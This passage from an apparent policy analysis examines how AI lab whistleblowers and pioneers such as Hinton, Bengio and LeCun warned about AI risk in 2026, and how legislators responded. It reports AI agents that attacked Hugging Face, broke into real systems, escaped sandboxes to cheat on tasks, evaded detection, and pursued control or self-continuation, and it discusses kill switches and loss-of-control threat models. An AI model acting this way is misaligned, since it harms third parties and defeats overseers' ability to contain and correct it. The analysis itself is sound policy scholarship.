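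For officials, it is more useful to compare former employees with the public. If a company uses a model in-house for four months before selling it, an employee who leaves today is four months ahead of its customers. After those four months, what she remembers about the model's abilities no longer gives her an advantage. By that standard, Coxon still had an advantage in October 2026, Turner had little or none, and Kokotajlo and Hinton had lost theirs long before. A former employee can gain a new advantage by joining an evaluator. Joe Benton, for example, went to METR after leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026.

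A former employee's knowledge of how a company works doesn't go out of date with each new model. They may know who can stop a release, whether managers earn more for launching on time, or what happened the last time the safety team objected. Hinton's ten years at Google may still help officials understand how it treats inconvenient research, though he left before the race with OpenAI had fully begun.

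Knowledge of a company's culture can go out of date suddenly, when people or rules change. Turner's account of Google was only a few months old at the New York hearing, but Hassabis had already moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chair, and Dean had left. Kokotajlo experienced OpenAI's policy on exit agreements, but the company dropped it weeks after he left. Officials who hear a former employee describe a company's culture should ask which of the people and policies are still there.

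### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views on X within two days. Leike's post in 2024 had 6.1 million and Sharma's in early 2026 had about 1 million, by Lichtenberg's count. X counts repeat views, so far fewer than 115 million people saw Coxon's post, but the gap between the three posts is too large for X's counting method to explain.

Politicians responded almost at once. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Democratic Senator Mark Kelly as saying that Washington "needs to wake up", and reports that Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. President Trump said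 he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development should slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Coxon's lack of a scientific reputation may have helped him. He was one of hundreds of similar researchers, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who had not campaigned on safety. Listeners who suspect Hinton of enjoying the attention, or professional campaigners of needing donations, have less reason to suspect Coxon. He had also just given up money, and he claimed to be reporting what ordinary staff say to one another, which Hinton can't do as a laureate who left in 2023.

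But Sharma and Leike weren't widely known either, and far fewer people saw their warnings. Something else must explain most of the difference between them and Coxon. Lichtenberg favours timing as the explanation. American opinion had turned against data centres during 2026, and by September at least 71 per cent of people in two polls opposed having one nearby. But 77 per cent of respondents in another poll worried about electricity prices, which is a very different concern from extinction. Recent accidents probably mattered more. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and in the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems.

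Coxon also had help from the AI safety community. He said he decided to leave on his own, but he then asked its members for advice, and they quickly spread his posts. Some of the groups involved have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Critics see a coordinated campaign for rules that would favour the largest companies. The community's help explains some of his reach, though safety groups had presumably wanted the earlier warnings to spread too.

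Chance may also partly explain the size of Coxon's audience. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of his audience is no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma or Hinton.

There are too few cases to separate the effect of fame from the effects of timing, allies and luck. Researchers could adapt the experiment that Huber and colleagues ran on journal reviewers by showing legislators' staff the same warning, attributed at random to a Nobel laureate, to an unknown engineer who left a laboratory last month, or to the same engineer who still holds shares in the laboratory. This would show which attribution makes the warning more persuasive, but it wouldn't explain why 2026 differed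 from 2024.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 the Council took evidence from Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner before considering ten bills on AI. It was the first Council hearing since 2022 that all 51 members could attend, according to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Coxon came voluntarily and in person, while the other two testified remotely under subpoena. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over ten hours. Chen (2026) reports, in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, that before the hearing Menin said whistleblowers deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard" and invited other employees to come forward, in confidence if they preferred.

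The three former employees mixed what they had seen with what they had read and what they expected. The table sorts some of their claims, most of them reported in Gioino (2026), *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

| Claim | Witness | Basis | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the companies' code, and people no longer check it carefully | Coxon | Recent work at two companies | Ask an embedded evaluator to sample code reviews |
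| Google signed the Pentagon contract before its staff had finished evaluating his proposal | Turner | He wrote the proposal | Question the staff and ask for the messages |
| OpenAI took days to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Kokotajlo | Public reports, two years after he left | Compare OpenAI's records |
| The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three | Turner | His own judgement | No direct check |
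| On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Coxon | His own judgement | No direct check |

Coxon's claim about code was probably the most valuable to the Council, because it was recent, specific and within his own experience, but the forecasts got more attention. Kokotajlo's strongest argument was one that any professor could have made from the published reports. He pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, so the tests had missed the problem.

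The Council also heard from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena companies that stayed away. SpaceXAI did not attend, and Menin said she would go to court. Of the four company witnesses, only Logan Graham of Anthropic runs a team that tests models. The others work on policy, so Graham was the only current insider councillors could ask about how the models behave.

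Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know, and that 1, 10 or 20 per cent would all be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", KSAT reported. It was at least honest, because nobody knows the risk. Turner had no measurement that Dwyer lacked, although his estimate of one in three sounded more informative.

Coxon was more cautious about the Council's own proposals. Asked about a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems, he said it might help in the short term but was unlikely to be enough. He also said the development of frontier models needed to slow down, though a city council has little power over that.

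## What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about

Hinton and LeCun each spent ten years or more at a large technology company, yet Hinton thinks AI could wipe out humanity and LeCun isn't worried about that. Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university, agrees with Hinton. Access to company models can't fully explain this pattern. They disagree about several questions, and seeing an unreleased model would help answer only some of them.

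### LeCun's argument

LeCun told Forlini, in an interview Fortune published on 1 October 2026, that he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction. The headline applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article it refers to recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He thinks the incidents were entirely preventable and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity.

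His other interviews fill in the rest of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world.
2. Systems that lack this intelligence are not dangerous.
3. Machines that do reach it will pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails that people build. They will have no urge to dominate, which is a product of human biology.
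4. Engineers will fix any faults as they appear.

He concludes that extinction is not a serious risk and that rules based on fear of it will do more harm than good.

The second premise comes from Handelsblatt's *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, where LeCun says he doesn't see these systems as dangerous because he doesn't consider them intelligent. This is the weakest step in the argument because unintelligent software can also be dangerous. The computer worm WannaCry, for example, disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

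The first two premises also cover only today's models. LeCun has said that the machines he is trying to build may take about a decade to mature, according to Fortune (2025). If he succeeds, his case for safety will depend entirely on the guardrails and the repairs. An official could learn more by asking him how he would control those machines than by asking about chatbots.

### Hinton's argument

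Hinton starts from instrumental convergence. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a sufficiently clever agent will try to stay switched on and gain more control, whatever its task. He also expects AI to become much more intelligent than people, partly because copies of a neural network can pool what they learn by sharing their weights, while people can only talk to one another. He can think of hardly any case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He concludes that AI could well take over, but his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance doesn't follow from these premises.

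In Hinton's argument, an agent seeks control only because control is useful for its task. It needs no urge to dominate, so LeCun's point about that urge doesn't quite answer the argument.

Hinton makes an exception for babies, who have a good deal of control over their mothers. In Las Vegas he suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct, but admitted that he didn't know how. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years, an AI that can act only on objectives people give it, with submission to humans and empathy among its guardrails. The two roughly agree on what a safe machine would be like, but LeCun treats building one as ordinary engineering, while Hinton thinks people may fail to do it in time.

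### Bengio's argument

Bengio relies more on recent incidents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". He regards autonomous agents as the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He argues in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that intelligence can serve bad goals, whether a person's or the AI's own.

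Bengio argues that AI agents already misbehave in ways nobody intended, that more capable agents could do more damage and hide it better, and that developers have no reliable way to prevent this. He therefore wants development to slow down, with treaties and controls like those on nuclear arms. He also proposes a different kind of AI, called "Scientist AI", that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

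When Bengio argues from agents that cheat on tests to agents that threaten humanity, he has to assume that agents' abilities will grow faster than people's ability to control them. He also has a stake in this argument, because his organization, LawZero, has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to build trustworthy AI.

### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a joint paper with scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) lists 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Another, Dawn Song, is both a Berkeley professor and Meta's vice president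 of AI research, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). The philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek also took part, so the computer scientists had help judging the effects on society. All the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

Their subject is the intelligence explosion that company and university researchers discussed in the 2025 interviews. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. If a system did this work as well as an expert, its copies could add the equivalent of millions of researchers and then help to build a better system.

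Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. As an invented example, suppose AI research first takes 12 months to double the abilities of the best system. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the tenth takes less than two months, but if each takes 20 per cent more, the tenth takes over five years. Some of the modelling the paper cites suggests progress could become ten times faster within 18 months of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

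The authors accept that this is far from certain. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles they mention, including limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take a long time however clever the researchers are. The authors think that, at the extreme, a loss of control could lead to human extinction.

Pachocki and Clark can see unreleased models, and Hinton and Bengio generally can't, yet all four co-authored a paper making the same argument. The dispute therefore doesn't divide insiders from outsiders. But people choose co-authors who agree with them, so the paper doesn't show how many people in either group share its view. The outside authors also had to rely partly on what companies report about themselves. For example, one of the paper's main figures is Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26 per cent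 of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

### Four disputes and what access would add

| Question | LeCun | Hinton and Bengio | Would access to frontier models help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models lead to human-level AI? | No | They could, by automating research | It would inform the dispute |
| Do harmful goals arise without anyone designing them? | No, people set the objectives | Yes, and they already have | It could settle this for existing models and inform it for later ones |
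| Can people fix faults step by step? | Yes | Perhaps not in time | It would inform the dispute |
| Would strict regulation mainly protect large firms? | Yes | No, it is needed for safety | It would leave this untouched |

In late October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed to show that a small AI model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). Someone with access to an unreleased model could run the same comparison on it. But a model with a better picture of the world isn't necessarily better at doing research or writing software, and LeCun's company depends on the approach behind the small model.

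A mathematical result from November doesn't contradict LeCun's view, because he had already made an exception for mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. A few days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, treated the proof as established and reported that Anthropic had cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

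Elon Musk said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already received 17 years of training. LeCun's comparison is a reasonable answer to Musk, but it is less relevant to the joint paper, because an AI system doesn't need to drive a car to do AI research. Language models might help researchers invent a system with human-level intelligence even if they can't reach that level themselves.

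LeCun says the agents that attacked Hugging Face did what they had been asked to do, while Bengio says they pursued goals nobody had specified. The transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined partly support both accounts. The agents were trying to get better scores on the tasks OpenAI had given them, but they recognised that the attack fell outside those tasks. Hinton's argument predicts this kind of behaviour, in which an agent uses harmful means to pursue an assigned goal. LeCun is right that a better sandbox could have stopped the attack, but the agents would still have been willing to try it.

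An investigator with training records could find out whether OpenAI's training had rewarded such behaviour. Outsiders have also contributed here by discovering emergent misalignment.

In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun compares AI's faults to email spam and scams, which people fixed. That worked because each unwanted message did little harm, people could see the problem, and nobody had to get the filter right the first time. Hinton and Bengio fear a failure that people can't reverse, and they fear running out of time. If progress became ten times faster, a regulator who took six months to write a rule would finish it after five years' worth of progress at today's pace.

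Companies hold much of the evidence on whether repairs last. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known real-world harm. That number means little unless we know how many tasks the models attempted. An evaluator with the full records could check whether each kind of fault becomes rarer after a repair or returns in the next model. The result would strengthen one side's case, but years of successful small repairs wouldn't prove that people could recover from a very large failure.

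Regulation is also in dispute. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to protect themselves, than about extinction. When Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack that used AI in November 2025, he told Senator Chris Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun thought Anthropic wanted legislators to restrict open-source models. He also had a conflict of interest, because he still worked for Meta, which had released such models.

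Whether he is right depends on the rule. The joint paper asks frontier companies to report how much of their research AI does and to admit embedded auditors, which would cost a small start-up nothing. It also suggests safety requirements for continued development, which could well protect the companies already ahead if they were expensive to meet. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) sensibly argues that officials should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American companies. To judge whether a rule would have that effect, officials would learn more from the costs of compliance in other industries than from any AI model.

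LeCun would rather regulate the uses of AI, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. Under that approach, a hospital's diagnostic software would have to meet safety rules, but a model that a company used only for its own research might not. The joint paper is mostly about such internal models. So the disagreement over regulation is partly about whether the danger could begin inside a company, before it has a product to regulate.

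### What three careers can show

Seeing a company's research does not consistently make scientists more or less worried about AI. LeCun is less worried than Bengio, although he spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist. Hinton and Pachocki also saw company research, but Hinton left Google worried and Pachocki signed the joint paper.

LeCun may not have seen enough at Meta for his views to count against the access explanation. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR, the laboratory he had founded, was "dying a slow death" while Meta put its commercial teams first. But the access explanation still doesn't account for Bengio, who worries without having worked for a frontier company. People at Meta have also held both opinions. In November 2026, a year after LeCun left, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Models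 had improved a great deal in that year, so he and LeCun were not judging the same evidence.

Bengio's case shows that people can take the danger seriously without inside access. LeCun's is slightly weaker evidence that years at a frontier company don't always make someone afraid. But three cases can't show whether access makes worry more or less likely on average. Even if careers had no effect, there would be a one-in-three chance that the man with the longest company career was the least worried. The three also differ in their research, funding and politics, any of which could matter more than access.

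Changes of mind are slightly better evidence, because they let us compare a person with his earlier self. Bengio turned his research towards the dangers of AI after the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could use. LeCun was as dismissive in his last month at Meta as he was almost a year later, so losing access seems to have made no difference to his view. Hinton became alarmed around the time he left Google, and could have been reacting to its internal research, to the public chatbots or to both.

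## How disagreement among eminent scientists affects policymakers

A legislator who hears Hinton warn of extinction and LeCun dismiss the risk can wait for scientists to agree, side with whichever one suits her, or look for better evidence. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which she is doing, because a politician who wants to do nothing can also call for more research.

### Whether to wait for scientists to agree

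Disagreement among scientists is a better reason to delay some rules than others. Suppose a legislator takes Hinton to mean a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and LeCun to mean zero. If she gives Hinton's view a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and LeCun's view the remaining weight, her estimate is *w* × 15 per cent. She should support a rule if her estimate is above a threshold, which is higher for costly rules and lower for rules that would greatly reduce the danger.

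| Rule | Risk that would justify it | Weight Hinton's view needs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious accidents | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Companies must be able to shut a model down | 1% | 7% |
| Companies must pause development | 10% | 67% |

On these figures, a legislator who is 98 per cent sure that LeCun is right should still support accident reporting. The dispute matters far more when deciding on a pause. LeCun could object that the thresholds are too low, but that is a claim about the cost of regulation, which economists can help check.

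Waiting makes sense if evidence that could change the decision is likely to arrive before the danger does. When Hinton tells Congress it has "maybe a year", he is saying that such evidence won't arrive in time.

Disagreement also lets politicians choose experts who agree with them. Politicians who want to protect AI companies and those who want to restrain them can both quote a Turing Award winner. A quotation in a speech therefore shows very little about a scientist's influence. Better evidence would be a politician changing position after hearing the scientist, or following the scientist's advice against the wishes of her party or donors.

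### What a little dissent does to public support

Most experiments on expert disagreement have tested members of the public, often on environmental questions. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment that varied how sure scientists appeared to be. Even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy. If the same is true of AI, one famous sceptic could reduce public support for a proposed law, even if most of the sceptic's colleagues disagreed.

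Agreement among scientists has the opposite effect. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leizerowitz and colleagues took a national sample of 1,104 people and gave some of them a message about the scientific consensus. People who came to see more agreement among scientists also became more likely to believe that climate change is happening.

But political conflict can cancel this out. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports a July 2014 experiment with 1,329 Americans in which politicisation of the science undermined a consensus message for nearly all partisans of either party. A joint statement by AI scientists might likewise lose much of its force once politicians accuse the signatories of serving a party.

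Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, so officials can report a consensus, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

### How two quotations can hide a consensus

Journalists often quote one expert on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this misleads people who also know how many experts take each side.

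In one of his experiments, 393 Americans each saw one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on. The economists largely agreed about two of them. For example, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were split on the other two, one of which was that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work (38 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed).

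All participants saw the percentages, and some also read a short comment from an economist on each side. Those who read the comments knew that Koehler had picked one from each side. On the carbon tax, one economist wrote "This is as clear as economics gets", while the other said the statement compared "two ineffective approaches".

People who read the comments were worse at telling the settled questions from the disputed ones. They saw less agreement on the settled questions, and were less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The effects were small, accounting for about 2.8 per cent of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors left unexplained, and 1.9 per cent for the question about policy. Even a small effect is surprising, since the correct percentages were on the same screen.

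Koehler found the same pattern with film reviews. The effect on people's ability to tell widely praised films from mediocre ones ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations, and was largest when participants had to rate each quotation, which made them pay attention to it. A legislator at a hearing also has to pay attention to the witnesses, and may remember them better than a percentage in a briefing paper.

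However, the two comments made little difference on questions where the economists really were divided. So whether putting Hinton next to LeCun is misleading depends on the question. It probably does little harm on extinction, where even company staff give very different estimates. It could do more harm on whether AI agents have broken into other companies' computers, because investigators have the records and nobody seriously denies it.

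Field's 2025 survey came closer to testing the effect of expert disagreement about AI risk, because some respondents read a short warning, but he didn't show anyone two experts who disagreed.

### Brazilian mayors and research evidence

Officials may react differently from the public. They have staff who can check claims, and they can question witnesses. They also have parties, donors and local employers to please, which gives them more reasons to reach a particular answer. An experiment on the public can't show which of these differences matters more.

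In the first experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores. The officials could then learn what a study of such a programme had found by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

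Officials who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and moved them further when the study was large. They didn't favour studies from poorer countries over American ones, although Brazil's income is closer to that of the poorer countries. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. On average, the officials showed little sign of accepting only the evidence that suited them.

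In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited the mayors of 881 municipalities to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers, and did not invite the mayors of 937 others. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of the uninvited municipalities were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, being invited raised the chance by about 4 points.

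This is good evidence that research can change what politicians do, but the conditions were about as favourable as they get. The letters were cheap, the studies had similar results, and a trusted association of municipalities ran the session. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation without any research might have worked as well. A law on frontier AI would be expensive for powerful companies, and its supporters have no set of randomised trials to cite. The mayors also never heard a second expert contradict the first. Researchers could test how disagreement affects officials by repeating the session and having some mayors also hear a critic of the letters.

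### California's SB 1047

In 2024, scientists took opposite sides on SB 1047, a California AI bill. The bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have needed the ability to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

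Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the AI regulation bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), a statement by an advocacy group, quotes them calling the bill "remarkably light-touch" for the size of the risk. Courthouse News reported that Elon Musk supported it too. LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image collection helped bring about the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks. Li argued that the bill would hamper academic research and open-source development. OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it.

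Politicians on both sides cited scientists. Wiener's press releases included endorsements from Hinton and Bengio, while Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, cited Li when she came out against the bill. The dispute didn't stop the legislature. The state Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and gave two main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give people "a false sense of security" when smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model for something risky.

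Newsom named no scientist in the message and didn't mention that scientists disagreed. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he said that any California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and that this one lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. His first objection, about small models, is a strange reason for a veto, because he could have asked for a broader bill.

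On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li would help lead California's work on AI safeguards. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) also names Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Newsom thus responded to a dispute among scientists by appointing a prominent scientist from the side that had opposed the bill. Li also had a possible conflict of interest, because she had just launched an AI company, World Labs, and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, had campaigned against SB 1047.

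Li's opposition made the veto easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that it caused the veto. Newsom began his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and companies had lobbied hard against the bill. Its supporters had lobbied too, and Pluribus News reported that people expected the veto. Newsom might well have vetoed the bill even if every scientist had supported it, or if none had commented.

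The experts Newsom appointed to find better evidence seem to have had more influence on the next law. The group published its report in June 2025, and on 29 September, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), a statement by a group that welcomed the law, says that it follows the experts' recommendations. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 mainly requires companies to be open about their safety practices, while SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits by the state. Newsom probably signed SB 53 both because of the experts and because it required less of companies.

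### Hinton's briefing to Congress

Congress heard a much narrower range of scientific opinion in September 2026. Bernie Sanders invited Hinton to brief members on 16 September with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has long campaigned for caution about AI, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) reported beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the three would have an hour and that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

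Sanders had held a similar event in April, where all four experts agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). A legislator who went only to these two events could have thought that scientists agreed about the danger. This is the reverse of the problem Koehler studied, and legislators may find it harder to spot because nobody in the room objects. But companies also had chances to speak to lawmakers in private. Sam Altman held closed-door meetings with them in the summer, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*.

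The September briefing wasn't a formal hearing, so there was no sworn testimony or transcript, and the public can't tell whether Hinton separated what he knew about neural networks from what he was guessing about politics. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) relays an NBC News report that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there.

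Hinton told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and would "get out of control unless we do something", NDTV Profit reports, and he called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". He also said that forecasts of superintelligence had shrunk from 30 or 50 years to a few. He cited "a lot of the researchers" for this, so his deadline for Congress depended partly on other people's forecasts. Cotra had worked with OpenAI's records of the attack, so she could give members evidence that Hinton hadn't seen himself.

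Later that day Kennedy tried to get his AI Emergency Button Act through the Senate. It would require developers of advanced models to install a "kill switch" that the companies would control. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. Paul said Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

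It is hard to tell whether Hinton prompted Kennedy's attempt, though the briefing may have affected its timing. Kill switches were already a popular idea in Congress, and a similar House bill had been in committee since July. Paul's objection is just as hard to interpret, because one senator's refusal doesn't show how the other 99 would have voted.

### What members of Congress proposed

Dozens of members of Congress had called for action the week before, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) and *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times) describe most of the main proposals. The last column of this table is an interpretation.

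| Proposal | Backers | Position in mid-September 2026 | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kill switch in advanced models | Kennedy (Republican) in the Senate; Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) in the House | Blocked in the Senate, in committee in the House | A company could lose control of a model, and a switch would still work |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bill promised | Companies could soon build something nobody can control |
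| Government testing for nuclear and biological dangers | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), in talks with Ted Cruz (Republican) | In preparation | A model could help someone make such weapons |
| A federal agency for AI | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Suggested | AI needs constant supervision, as nuclear power and aviation do |
| A select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego and Lieu (Democrats) | Under discussion | Congress knows too little |

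Only the proposals for a pause and a ban depend heavily on who is right about extinction. A member of Congress who agrees with LeCun on extinction could still support a select committee, or testing models for biological weapons risks if she thought criminals might misuse them. Disagreement among the pioneers therefore doesn't explain why Congress had passed none of the other proposals.

Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found disagreement even about the most promising talks, which were in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI supported the talks, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared they would let companies police themselves. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies.

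Alarming forecasts may also have put off some members of Congress. A senior Democrat told Solender that people who brought "extreme predictions" usually damaged their own credibility. The same Democrat supported a select committee, partly because its members would "do that work for me". So scientists who fail to persuade a legislator about extinction can still add to the pressure on Congress to learn more.

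### Lobbying, party and competition with China

President Trump dismissed the risk of extinction on 10 September, six days before Hinton's briefing. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that Trump was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. He didn't cite LeCun or any other scientist in the remarks Constantin quotes. A president who thinks coming second to China would be a disaster has a reason to reject a slowdown even if he takes Hinton seriously.

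Party also affected how politicians treated the warnings. Most members who called for urgent action were Democrats. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon was working with non-profits that donate to liberal causes. If the climate experiment's findings also apply to AI, such accusations could weaken a scientific warning even among people who don't support Trump.

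Companies spent heavily to influence AI rules. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the AI industry, spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who had championed state AI laws. Other politicians may have taken this as a warning, though industry groups mostly backed likely winners and sometimes offset one another's spending.

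Lack of time was a simpler obstacle. By 11 September the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats were already talking about 2027. Some members disliked the idea of a select committee because it might take work from their own committees. All of these obstacles would have existed even if Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had agreed completely.

The scientists clearly helped put AI risk on the agenda, but it is much harder to find a vote or bill in September 2026 that they changed. A researcher could look for such a change by asking legislators and their staff to write down their positions before and after a private briefing. Speeches are poor evidence of influence because politicians often quote experts to defend decisions they have already made.

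### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

Governments can also get scientific advice without choosing between famous scientists. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, summarises the research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations, so experts who disagree about regulation can work on it together. Advisers to the first full edition, in January 2025, included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about catastrophic risk.

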